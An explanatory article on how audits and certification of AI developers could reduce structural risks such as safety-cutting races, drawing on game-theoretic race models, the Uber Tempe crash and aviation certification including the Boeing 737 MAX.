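# Auditing and certifying AI systems to reduce structural risk

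## What audits, certificates and structural risk are

In an audit of an AI developer, an outside party examines whether the developer's claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet a stated standard. Certification adds a formal statement by an outside body that a specific item, such as one version of a model, met a named standard. Both practices are routine in other fields, where accountants audit company books and testing laboratories certify electrical appliances, but they are new in AI. Advocates want them for several reasons, including safer products and insurable risks.

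A less familiar reason to audit AI systems is structural risk, which arises when AI changes the incentives and environment in which people, firms and states act, or when those incentives shape AI. Suppose two companies each want to test a model for another three months, but both release early because each expects the other to. The public then faces more risk than either company wanted, even though nobody has misused the models and they may work as designed. Reliable evidence of each other's testing might reduce the pressure to release early.

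### Structural risk

The term "structural risk" comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. Analysts at the time mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse (someone makes a fake video to disrupt an election) and accidents (a self-driving car misreads the road). Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that people who sort risks this way tend to look only at the last step of a causal chain, where they find a culprit or a faulty system. These people then mostly propose remedies for that step, such as ethics guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for offenders, and overlook whatever made the harmful step likely.

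Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railways before 1914. The timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent account of the war's origins, this helped push states that were acting largely out of defence and uncertainty into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

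AI could similarly change the structure around it. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state keeping weapons that would survive a first attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, even a state with purely defensive aims would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis. This could lead to a war in which no AI system took part. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. Much of the evidence is still missing, and *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far.

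Structure also influences AI. In a well-documented case from March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, contrary to early commentary that blamed brittle vision software. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off, they wrote, because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

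Nine months after that article, the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). They confirm that Uber had deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software drove. The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", lost her tracking history at each change, and registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber said it had built in because of concerns about false alarms. This motive is more technical than the one in the earlier article, but the two are compatible.

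The NTSB named the human operator's distraction as the probable cause. She spent 34 percent of the car's moving time on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. The board listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes the board's chair, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions".

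Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest deciding whether the structural view is worth taking by asking if the level of risk would stay about the same had one agent behaved differently. They write that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. The Uber case shows why the test asks about the level of risk rather than a single outcome. An attentive operator would probably have avoided or softened the crash, so one person's behaviour did decide whether Herzberg died. But replacing the operator might not have changed the level of risk much. The NTSB treats long distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation, and Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so a different operator under the same arrangements would have faced the same temptation to stop paying attention.

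*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, applies the test to harms instead of levels of risk. It calls a harm structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. Herzberg's death probably wouldn't count as structural under this definition. The older wording is more useful for designing an audit, because an auditor has to judge conditions before anyone knows which harm those conditions will produce.

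### Is the category too vague?

Most real harms mix malice, error and bad incentives, so critics can fairly ask what the word "structural" refers to. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, describes structure mainly as a perspective on risk, and only secondarily as a class of risks. Any risk can have structural causes, even one that looks like an accident, so on this view it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and how much changing them would reduce it.

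Krueger (2023) is less restrained and, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, puts the large majority of existential risk from AI in the structural class and compares it to climate change. Under the post's own article, a commenter objected to calling what Uber's engineers did an "accident", since they must have seen that they were trading safety for appearances. The post's author largely conceded, writing that things go wrong through ill intent, incompetence or incentives, often all three, and that sorting cases by which one is "mostly" to blame is unclear and perhaps unnecessary. Another commenter recommended the law's scale, which runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to accident. However, that scale grades the blame of individuals and leaves out the pressures they were under.

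The concession seems right, and it makes little practical difference. After the Uber crash, a regulator needs to know whether different rules or better information would have made disabling the brake less attractive, and it can work that out without deciding whether the crash was structural. Some researchers continue to refine the category. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides it into antecedent structural causes, antecedent system causes and harmful feedback loops. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their technical programme because, they argue, these risks often need new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address.

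### One model, five procedures

Audits and certificates are institutions of that kind. They matter most where outsiders cannot find out the facts for themselves. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, borrow the term "Potemkin attributes" for properties that only insiders can identify. One of their examples is how extensively a developer tested its system, which the two suspicious companies above would want to know about each other.

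Five procedures concern such facts, and writers often confuse them. The example of an imaginary company, Northmoor, and its model, Tarn, can show how they differ.

An evaluation measures what an AI system can do under certain conditions. For example, someone gives Tarn a hundred hacking tasks and it completes twelve. Someone still has to judge whether twelve is too many. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more widely, for any analysis of a system or of the organisation that runs it, so anyone comparing documents has to check which sense each one uses.

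An audit starts from claims and requirements. Northmoor says that it ran the hacking tasks on the final version of Tarn, and that sales managers cannot overrule its safety team. The auditor reads the test logs, reruns a sample of the tasks, interviews staff and compares what it finds with a written standard. That standard has to exist beforehand, according to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work. The same document closes a loophole. If Northmoor hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control, the consultant's work still counts as first-party, in other words as Northmoor checking itself. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, list four forms that auditing could take:

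- an independent body with government-backed power to impose sanctions
- several agencies within one government
- private expert organisations
- internal auditors whose results the company publishes, at least in part

By the ISO/IEC definition the internal version is self-assessment, however candid the publication.

Certification turns audit findings into a public statement, for example, that Tarn version 3, as sold through Northmoor's online service, met standard X on 1 March and that the certificate lasts six months. If Northmoor makes the statement itself, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. The certifier can repeat its checks, or suspend or withdraw the certificate, for instance after Northmoor retrains the model. Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certificates fail. They call it "symbol-substance decoupling" when Tarn carries the certificate without meeting the standard, and "means-ends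 decoupling" when Tarn meets the standard but the standard does not achieve what its designers wanted. For example, an accurate certificate for Tarn's hacking score might do nothing to reassure a competitor who is worried about the unannounced model Northmoor is training next.

Accreditation covers the auditor or certifier, not Tarn. An accreditation body examines them and formally attests that they are competent, impartial and consistent in a given kind of work. Older documents may mention the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which ceased operations on 1 January 2026. The archived page *What is certification?* (2021) now directs visitors to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

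A licence is legal permission. Without one, Northmoor may not release Tarn, or perhaps even train it. Companies can seek certificates voluntarily, but a licence is mandatory for everyone doing the activity, and a government may require a certificate as a condition of granting one. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended a similar system. It asked Arizona to require an application from anyone testing automated cars, including a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the application before granting a permit.

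| Party | What it does | Who can fill the role |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter | Writes the requirements and keeps them up to date | A public authority, a trade association or a group of certifiers |
| Developer | Makes claims, opens its records, corrects faults | Northmoor |
| Auditor | Gathers evidence and compares it with the standard | A private firm, a non-profit or a public agency |
| Certifier | Issues, suspends and withdraws the certificate | The auditor itself or a separate body |
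| Accreditor | Checks the auditor and the certifier | A body whose authority comes from government, contracts or market acceptance |
| Regulator | Grants licences, may require audits, penalises false claims | A government agency |
| Those who rely on the result | Buy, insure, invest, regulate or hold back because of it | Customers, insurers, investors, governments, rival developers |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. Cihon and colleagues describe a planned Danish label for data security and data ethics under which a single body, funded by certification fees, would set the criteria, review applications and carry out limited audits. They saw a moral hazard in this arrangement because the body would earn more money if it certified more applicants.

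### Proposals from 2018 to 2026

The idea of certifying AI is older than today's large language models, and the early schemes mostly had consumers and public purchasers in mind.

- 2018: Australia's Chief Scientist, Alan Finkel, proposed a voluntary "Turing Certification" for developers and low-risk systems, partly on the model of Fairtrade, which Australia had still not enacted when Cihon and colleagues reviewed it in 2021.
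- April 2020: Brundage and colleagues' *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argued that ethics principles were not enough, and called for a task force to research how to conduct and fund third-party audits.
- Summer 2020: Malta launched a government programme that certified an AI system for one particular use, and by May 2021 it had received no applications.
- May 2021: Cihon and colleagues compared seven programmes and proposals, including Malta's and a European Commission plan for mandatory outside assessment of high-risk systems, and found that none certified the management of the development process.
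- December 2021: *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) presented third-party auditing as a way for developers to show good practice without publishing private data, and one that sidesteps several antitrust concerns.
- January 2026: Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed audits of whole companies with deep access to non-public information, graded by four AI Assurance Levels, along with accreditation for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" to hold them to account.

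Mistrust between rivals gets little attention in this literature. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues listed questions that verifiable claims should answer, including whether a developer could check that its competitors were following best practice instead of cutting corners. Cihon and colleagues suggested that certifying research programmes might build trust among rival groups working on the most advanced AI, and that an international regime might one day resemble those for nuclear, chemical and biological materials. The 2026 proposal gives far more detail on how to audit, but the four risks it would have auditors examine are misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. It mentions the pressure to cut corners as a reason for wide participation, and discusses international stability only in an appendix. A developer could pass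 an audit on all four risks and its rivals might still know little about what it planned to build next.

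## Deciding whose mistrust the scheme should reduce

A certificate lowers structural risk only if it changes someone's behavior, so the designer of a scheme has to decide early whose behavior it should change. If Northmoor earns a certificate for Tarn, a competitor might keep to its own testing schedule because it no longer expects Northmoor to rush. A hospital might feel safe buying Tarn, or a foreign government might decide it can hold back a military project. These audiences have different doubts, so evidence that reassures one may not reassure another.

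### Rivals, the public and states

The heads of two leading AI companies have described the mistrust between developers. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Neither answer committed a company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do. But they do show that the companies lack a way to know whether the others have really slowed down, including on models that nobody outside has heard of.

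The public's problem is different because customers cannot directly judge the safety of a complex model, just as they cannot judge that of aviation software, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*). Two developers could trust each other completely and still settle on a level of risk that everyone else would reject. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of racing, separates the effect of the contest from the effects of impatience and of a hazard that falls partly on others. Reassuring developers about their rivals would reduce only the effect of the contest.

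Secrecy makes mistrust between states harder to reduce. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race, presumably between the United States and China, would hinder cooperation on safety research, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought that the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from them. No higher authority can inspect both governments, so a certificate meant for a rival state has to be reliable even if a government helps to deceive the checker.

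What an auditor has to examine depends on whom the scheme is meant to reassure. For customers, the auditor can examine the product on sale, but a competitor cares more about what is still in the laboratory, and a rival state also worries about undeclared laboratories. If the aim is to slow a race, it seems sensible to start with rival developers under one government, because that government can require all of them to take part.

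### How a certificate could slow a race

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, consider companies that would like to be more careful than competition lets them be. Being careful means testing for longer, delaying releases and sometimes abandoning a project, which is expensive if the first company to finish takes most of the reward. If one company shortens its tests, it can expect to finish higher in the race and its competitors lower, so they shorten theirs too. The companies all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous products.

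Drug companies also want to reach the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make failures expensive in such established industries. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI, where buyers and regulators know less about the product and the law is less settled. They list five conditions that would make a company more willing to be careful:

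- more confidence that the others will be careful too, which they call trust
- a larger gain if everyone is careful
- a smaller loss if the company is careful and the others are not
- a smaller gain from rushing while the others are careful
- a larger loss if everyone rushes

An audit most directly affects trust. Askell and colleagues recommend that developers open more of their work to oversight, of which certification is one form, so that they can show one another that they follow suitable norms. They suggest doing this in small steps, so that each side has less to gain by cheating at any one step. A certificate would let Northmoor show that it follows such norms without handing its records to a competitor. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may disagree about what counts as breaking an agreement. Certification might help with this, because a certifier must have a written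 standard that defines a breach.

The argument assumes that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that this may be false, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and often do better. They describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. If speed brings little reward, developers have less reason to cut corners, and certificates matter less.

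### A worked example

How much trust is enough depends on the payoffs. In an example with invented numbers, Northmoor and a competitor, Eastlake, each choose to be careful or to rush. They get 10 each if both are careful and 4 each if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 8 and the careful one gets 0.

Let p be Northmoor's estimate of the probability that Eastlake is careful. Care is worth 10p to Northmoor, and rushing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), so care is better only if p is above 2/3. Northmoor would do best if both were careful, but if it thinks the odds are even, care is worth 5 and rushing is worth 6, so it rushes.

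Now an auditor examines Eastlake. Suppose careful companies pass 95% of the time and careless ones pass with probability f. By Bayes' rule, a pass moves Northmoor's estimate from 1/2 to 0.95 / (0.95 + f), which exceeds 2/3 only if f is below 47.5%. If 20% of careless companies pass, the estimate rises to 83% and Northmoor chooses care. If 60% of them pass, it rises only to 61%, so Northmoor still rushes. If Northmoor had started from 1/3, f would have to be below about 24% for a pass to persuade it to choose care.

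Nobody knows f for AI audits. It depends partly on how easily a careless developer can mislead the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues write that auditors can rule out serious deception only at the highest of their four assurance levels, which is not yet feasible. The calculation also treats Eastlake's care as fixed, but Eastlake is making the same calculation about Northmoor. If only Eastlake has a certificate, Eastlake has no new reason to trust Northmoor, so Northmoor should expect Eastlake to rush. Each company therefore needs a certificate and needs to know that the other company has seen it.

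If the reward for rushing alone rises from 8 to 12, rushing is worth 12p + 4(1 − p), which is more than 10p for every possible p. Even a perfectly accurate certificate would not stop Northmoor from rushing, because Northmoor would still do best by rushing if it were sure that Eastlake was careful.

Mutual care then needs a penalty. If auditors catch half of all violations, a penalty of size F costs a rushing company F/2 on average, so F has to be at least 4 to bring the 12 down to 10. At exactly 4, Northmoor is indifferent even when it is certain that Eastlake will be careful. At 5, it needs to be 75% confident of Eastlake's care, and at 6, only 50%. Above 8, it does best to be careful whatever Eastlake does. A larger penalty can therefore make up for weaker trust, and the designer of a scheme has to find out which of the two is lacking. The question of where such penalties could come from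 belongs with the question of how to get developers to take part.

### Knowing what a rival can do

A well-known model suggests that rivals can know too much about each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

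A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, since abandoning all safety gains a team only one point.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out the equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing its safety level alone, under three assumptions about what the teams know. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

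| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), capability matters more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Moderate enmity (e = 0.5), capability matters less (µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. When they know everyone's, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a leader who is 0.3 points ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, because the team just behind would overtake it if it were any more careful. When teams know only their own capabilities, weaker teams take more risks and stronger ones can be more careful, so a reckless winner is likely only if all the teams are weak. Adding competitors also raises the risk in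 most cases. In the first setting, going from two teams with no information to five raises it from zero to 60%.

The table also shows that the harm from publicity depends on enmity. In the second row, sharing capabilities is safer than letting each team know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues recommend more sharing in some such cases, and note that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

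Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax a strong assumption in this model, which is that the highest score always wins. In their version two states race, and a better score raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a small lead matters. If the states' net scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

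exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

As m grows without limit, the equilibrium with public capabilities becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues found. At lower values of m, public information is safer than private information. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, private information becomes safer once m exceeds about 6. At that value, a state that is level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by giving up a tenth of its total safety.

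States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had learned that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Reliable information about capability might have prevented some of that race. Sputnik, also launched in 1957, intensified competition. It showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

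Laggards may not give up so readily. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports the opposite tendency. In this 2026 experiment, pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more right away and moved a participant along faster, but made a setback more likely if that participant won or tied. The risk fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment is a loose guide to races in which a disaster would harm everyone. The level of hostility between rivals also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, a laggard waits until it catches up before using a risky technology if the two states are only moderately hostile or if the laggard is weak.

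### Knowing what a rival is doing

In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu and their colleagues, the public information is about capability. No team can check how much safety another has chosen or respond to a rival that slows down. A certificate of careful development would supply the missing information about safety.

Fudenberg and Koh come closer to it. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. The further the leading firm goes, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. While the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. This resembles the version of the Northmoor example where rushing alone pays 12. Once the risk is high enough, a firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops, as in the version where rushing alone pays 8.

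If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a definite threshold, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then find it best to stop too. If firms learn of a stop very slowly, this reasoning fails and they may race until disaster. If they learn of it moderately quickly, they eventually stop, but each would rather stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped.

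Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm is unsure whether its rival is the kind that never stops. In their simplified setting, the firms always race to disaster when trust is low, while two reasonable firms almost never do when trust is very high. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and speeding up detection can make disaster more likely before it makes it less likely. A firm that expects to learn fairly soon whether its rival has stopped may wait to find out instead of stopping at once.

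If a company changes its conduct at a random time of year, an annual audit reveals the change six months later on average. That may be soon enough to matter but too late to hold a bargain together. Real companies can also resume training the day after an auditor leaves, which the model does not allow. Companies therefore need continuing evidence that a rival has paused, for as long as the pause lasts.

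### Certifying care without advertising capability

Evidence of care and evidence of capability can thus have opposite effects on rivals. If Northmoor proves that it completed its tests and kept its safeguards, Eastlake has less reason to rush. But if Northmoor proves that its next model is three weeks ahead of Eastlake's, Eastlake may cut its own testing by a month. A scheme meant to calm rivals should publish evidence of care and reveal little about capability.

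The auditor still needs both. The precautions Northmoor should take depend on how dangerous its model is, so an auditor who cannot see what the company is training cannot tell whether its precautions are adequate. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to training processes and to records of how a company divides its computing power, while allowing public summaries to omit sensitive details. That arrangement suits rival developers. The certificate might state that Northmoor met every requirement that applied to its models, without saying which requirements applied.

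Some information about capability will be revealed anyway. If the standard demands extra safeguards only for models that can break into well-defended networks, Eastlake can infer from a certificate mentioning those safeguards that Tarn has such a model. Leaving the safeguards off the certificate would withhold information that customers and the public may reasonably want. A regulator could receive the full report while competitors see only the statement about conduct, but then the public would have to trust the regulator.

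Hiding capability can also backfire if developers are trying to agree on a pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 result that, when two firms choose how fast to advance, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also includes such secrecy in its race model, where rivals see a capability only after a delay before deployment. If developers agree not to pass a certain level, an auditor needs to check that they stay below it. The auditor could confirm that Northmoor is below the limit without saying by how much, which would avoid announcing a close race.

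A scheme that certified only the leading developer would miss much of the risk if the companies trailing it were also running dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to races in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, and find that the more the loser's safety counts, the more dangerous the race becomes. Each side bears the burden of its own care but shares the benefit with the other, so both take less care.

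### Structural harms beyond the reach of one audit

Racing is only one kind of structural risk. Others, such as the gradual loss of human skills and large economic changes, are not among the four risks that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine.

Leaving these harms out is defensible. Hospitals might start using Tarn to read scans and train fewer radiologists. Each hospital's decision would be sensible and Tarn would be accurate, but 15 years later too few people would be left who could notice if it started making mistakes. An auditor at Northmoor would find nothing wrong. If Northmoor withdrew Tarn, the hospitals would probably buy a similar model from Eastlake, so the risk would hardly change.

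Which harms an audit of one company can reach depends mostly on where the evidence lies and who could act on it:

- Pressure to cut corners is within reach. An auditor can read the minutes of a release decision, see whether managers shortened a test after a competitor's announcement, and check whether bonuses depend on launch dates.
- Privacy erosion and monopoly are partly within reach. An auditor can check what data a company collects or whether its contracts lock customers in, but the overall effect depends on the whole market.
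- Job losses, loss of skills and escalation in a military crisis are mostly out of reach, because they come from the combined decisions of customers, employers or governments.

Where audits can't reduce a harm themselves, they could at least supply figures. If auditors confirmed how many hospitals used each developer's model and for which tasks, a health agency could use the totals to decide how many radiologists to keep training. The agency would be reducing the risk, with the audits as one of its sources. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say a collective norm requires a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines, and the political means to punish violations credibly. Of these, an audit mainly provides the monitoring.

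### Does certification make a dangerous race acceptable?

Someone who thinks the AI race itself is the main danger can object to certifying the developers at all. On this view, a certificate shifts attention from whether anyone should be building such systems to whether they are being built properly. The official mark also reassures customers, investors and ministers, which gives developers money and political cover to go faster.

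The objection has some support in the goals of auditing's advocates. Brundage and colleagues want audits both to improve safety and to enable "more confident investment in and deployment of frontier AI". If auditing works as they intend, more money will flow to the companies that pass. Total risk could then rise or fall. Suppose, for illustration, that a rushed release carries a 5% chance of disaster and a certified one 2%. If certificates lead people to accept three releases instead of one, the chance of at least one disaster rises from 5% to almost 6%.

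A defender of certification can answer that developers are already racing without certificates, and that refusing to examine them would not slow them down. People who want to stop the race also need some of the same auditing arrangements. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop at the threshold because each can see that the other has stopped, and in practice someone has to check. Auditors who already have access to several developers, and whom those developers trust with secrets, could verify a pause much sooner than a new inspectorate could.

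This answer is convincing only if the scheme can refuse applicants. A standard that covers only a developer's procedures will pass any developer with good procedures, however dangerous the model. The designer can avoid this by denying certificates above a set level of risk, and by having each certificate state that it does not endorse the pace of development. The objection would be stronger if every applicant passed and certified developers kept shortening their tests whenever a competitor announced a release.

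## What certification has done in other safety-critical industries

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power can refuse or withdraw approval, and both industries have become much safer over the past half-century. Certification deserves some of the credit, though the bodies that issue certificates probably overestimate how much. Makers of some breast implants, diesel cars and cladding panels that later caused scandals also held valid certificates.

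### Civil aviation

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft in stages. The manufacturer must first show, through analysis, ground tests and flight tests, that its design meets the published safety rules. If the FAA agrees, it issues a type certificate. A production certificate then allows the manufacturer to build copies, if its quality controls can ensure that each copy matches the approved design. Every aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can carry passengers.

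Oversight continues after an aircraft is delivered. Manufacturers and airlines have to report certain failures, and the FAA can order everyone who owns a given type of aircraft to inspect it, repair it or stop flying it. The NTSB investigates accidents but doesn't write the rules or issue the certificates, so it can find fault with the FAA without having to judge its own work.

With the Boeing 787, the later stages caught a fault that the first had missed. In January 2013 a lithium battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later the FAA grounded the US fleet, and it let the aircraft fly again in April. Nobody died. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the NTSB later criticised the FAA for overlooking the design flaw during type certification.

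Commercial flying has become much safer. In 2018 the FAA calculated that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years, and from 2010 to 2018 US airlines had a single passenger death. MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and Jan Reyes Medina estimated the worldwide risk at one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The period of very few US deaths ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and a regional jet collided over Washington, killing 67 people, but that accident had little to do with the jet's design.

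Nobody has isolated certification's share of this improvement. Over the same decades, airlines gained cockpit alarms for approaching terrain and nearby aircraft, realistic simulators, and better weather forecasts. They also had a commercial reason to be safe. Brundage and colleagues point out that far fewer people would fly if flying were not safer than other ways of travelling.

An approved design is not enough to make flying safe. Small private aircraft also have type certificates, yet in the United States they have roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, a far higher rate than airliners. Airlines in some countries also have many more passenger deaths per boarding than airlines elsewhere that fly the same Boeing and Airbus models, so much of the difference must come from training, maintenance and local supervision. These comparisons can't show how many deaths type certificates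 prevent, because practically every airliner has one. The benefit of reporting faults and grounding aircraft is easier to see, as with the 787's batteries.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing was under pressure from the A320neo, a new fuel-efficient aircraft from its rival Airbus. It put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. The size and position of the engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on just one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air.

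The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the plane's nose down. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did.

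The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to check compliance on its behalf. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. (Brundage and colleagues give a figure of 96%, presumably counted differently.)

A high share does not by itself explain the crashes. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, at a time when American airliners were exceptionally safe. It mattered more which tasks the FAA gave away and what Boeing's employees told it afterwards. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, who went through an estimated 600,000 pages of records, traced what Boeing knew:

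- 2012: A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds.
- 2013: Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the employees who represented the FAA concurred.
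- 2015: Another such representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing delivered the aircraft with that vulnerability.
- March 2016: Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speed. Within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

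Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the simulator result, and the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In several cases, no rule required them to.

Certification gave Boeing a reason to play down what was new. Describing a function as new would have meant more scrutiny from the FAA and perhaps simulator training for pilots, which Boeing had set out to spare its customers. In any scheme that examines new products closely and modified ones lightly, an applicant can save time and money by passing off a new product as a modified one. Northmoor could do this by presenting a heavily retrained model as a minor update called Tarn 3.1.

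The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General was more restrained in February 2021 than the committee's staff, who wrote of "regulatory capture". It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. However, the process gave poor guidance on adding new technology to old models, and the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This account is more worrying for someone designing a certification scheme, because it means an aircraft could satisfy the procedure and still have a fatal flaw.

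There were warnings beforehand. In Boeing's November 2016 survey of the FAA's representatives at the company, 39% of those who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Government auditors had already found that the FAA's checks on delegated work often caught minor problems, such as paperwork errors, instead of threats to critical systems. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, including over lightning protection on the 787.

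Penalties were also small. By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, over matters ranging from tools left inside aircraft to subcontractors who falsified certification records. It settled them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the agreement. The initial payment was about 0.015% of the more than $80 billion in gross profit Boeing made over roughly the same period as the violations.

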